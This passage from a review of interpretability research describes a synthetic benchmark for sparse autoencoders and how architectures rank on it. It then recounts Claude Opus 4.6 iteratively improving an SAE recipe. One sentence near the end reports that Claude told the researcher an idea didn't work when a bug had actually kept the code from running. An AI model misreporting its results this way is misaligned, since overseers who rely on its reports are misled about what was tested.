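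*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends publishing the share of dead latents, the rate of duplicates and the agreement across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. It also recommends testing latents by intervention: removing a latent should remove its concept from the model's responses, and activating it alone should produce the behaviour. These tests give more direct evidence of a latent's meaning than any loss does, but they take more work per latent.

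### Data with known directions

Since the true features of a language model are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations from features they chose themselves. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions, and they produce each activation as follows:

1. Draw a normally distributed random number for every feature. The numbers share 25 common components, so some features tend to have high values together.
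2. Let a feature fire if its number exceeds a threshold. For a feature that should fire 10% of the time, the threshold is 1.28. Firing rates fall from 40% for the commonest feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
3. Give each firing feature a random size, typically between 4 and 5.
4. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each feature has up to four children. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire. A stronger parent makes its child stronger.
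5. Multiply each firing feature's direction by its size, add up the results and add a constant vector.

The feature directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between each feature and its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would give the same average in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Each SAE gets three scores: the variance it explains, the average similarity between its decoder columns and the true feature directions after one-to-one matching, and the F1 score of its latents as detectors of those features.

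The ranking of SAEs depends on the score used. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of how well they recovered the true features. Matryoshka SAEs explained less variance than most but did best on both recovery measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were in between. These rankings held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy.

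Matching pursuit SAEs apparently reduce their error by using chance overlaps between directions. When the number of dimensions was reduced, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance but their latents resembled the true features less. The other SAEs explained less variance. A flexible encoder has more ways to use these overlaps than a simple one, which may be why the simple encoder has been hard to beat.

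Stronger correlations between features had a similar but smaller effect on most SAEs, raising variance explained and slightly lowering F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to latents mixing correlated features, which also makes an SAE with too low an L0 look better than the correct dictionary.

Even a perfect encoder wouldn't remove the problem. In a later test, a decoder with 4,096 columns, trained directly on the true firings, reached an average similarity of about 0.87 to the true directions. Minimizing the squared error pulls its columns away from the correct directions because they also have to make up for the 12,288 features that have no latent.

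The encoder could also be better. Logistic regression probes trained with the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a best case, because real features may not be single directions and may relate to each other in ways the data leave out. The benchmark's rarest feature also fires relatively often, about once in 2,000 samples, so it appears in 40% of batches of 1,024. In a language model, a feature may occur once in a million tokens. Settings that exist mainly to keep rare latents alive, such as a small ε in Adam, will therefore have less effect on this benchmark than they might on a real model.

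### Claude's search for a better recipe

In March 2026, one of the benchmark's developers told Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, to improve SAE performance on the standard dataset. Claude worked in a loop, and in each round it chose an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs and wrote a report. The researcher occasionally edited a list of ideas to try. One SAE takes about 20 minutes to train on a single GPU, so Claude could test many ideas.

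The best F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 after another day, about the same as the probes. The average similarity to the true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84, still below the 0.87 that a perfect encoder reached.

The final recipe was a Matryoshka SAE with five changes. The most original was an extra encoder step adapted from LISTA, a 2010 method. The SAE computes its latent values, reconstructs the activation and passes the remaining error through the encoder again. It adds 0.3 times the result to the latent values and then selects the active latents.

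The tied encoder from the section on weight constraints shows why this can help. Its two latents had values of 2.6 and 2.2 on a token whose true values were 2 and 1, because each latent also responded to the other's feature. The reconstruction is therefore too large, leaving an error of (−1.32, −0.96). Passing this error through the same encoder gives −1.32 and −1.56. Adding 0.3 times these numbers to the latent values lowers them to 2.20 and 1.73, which reduces the squared error from 2.66 to 0.76.

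Running more than three rounds of this correction, or learning the 0.3 instead of keeping it fixed, tended to raise the variance explained but make the latents track the true features less well. The matching pursuit SAEs showed the same pattern.

The other changes affect only training:

- k starts high and falls linearly to its target. Earlier tests had not compared this with a constant k, but here it helped.
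- The nested subsets in the Matryoshka loss have 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. Normally, the loss of every larger subset also trains the latents in the smaller ones. Claude kept this only for the full dictionary, so the first 128 latents learn from their own loss and from that of all 4,096.
- The code sorts latents by how often they fire before forming the subsets. A latent that happens to learn a common feature late in the order moves forward and doesn't have to unlearn it.
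- The loss gives slightly more weight to badly reconstructed samples. With the coefficient Claude chose, 0.002, a sample whose loss is 200 higher than another's counts about 1.5 times as much. This brought only a small gain.

Claude found the encoder step and the weighted loss in published papers without prompting. The decreasing k and the gradient change were already options in the researcher's code. Claude also made mistakes that a person had to catch. In one round, a bug kept the new code from running, and Claude reported that the idea didn't work.

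The gains have not clearly carried over to language models. With the weight of 0.3, the extra encoder step seemed to break SAEs trained on real activations, and with smaller weights the researcher couldn't tell its effect from noise. The researcher most expects sorting by frequency to help, but there is no firm measurement yet. Testing one change properly on *SAEBench* takes several seeds and several values of L0, which can cost more than $1,000 in compute, and the scores often move in different directions.

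Some of the improvement may also be specific to this dataset. Claude chose each change by its score on the same synthetic model that supplied the final result, so it may have kept changes that suited that model or scored well by chance. Another researcher, who had set Claude agents to the same task two weeks earlier, got an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which checks each active latent after encoding and switches it off if removing it would hardly hurt the reconstruction. This method works on a trained SAE without retraining, so testing it on a language model should take much less compute, but nobody had done so when the researcher described it. The developer who ran the first search planned to build a set of synthetic models with different properties, which would show whether a recipe found on one works on the others.
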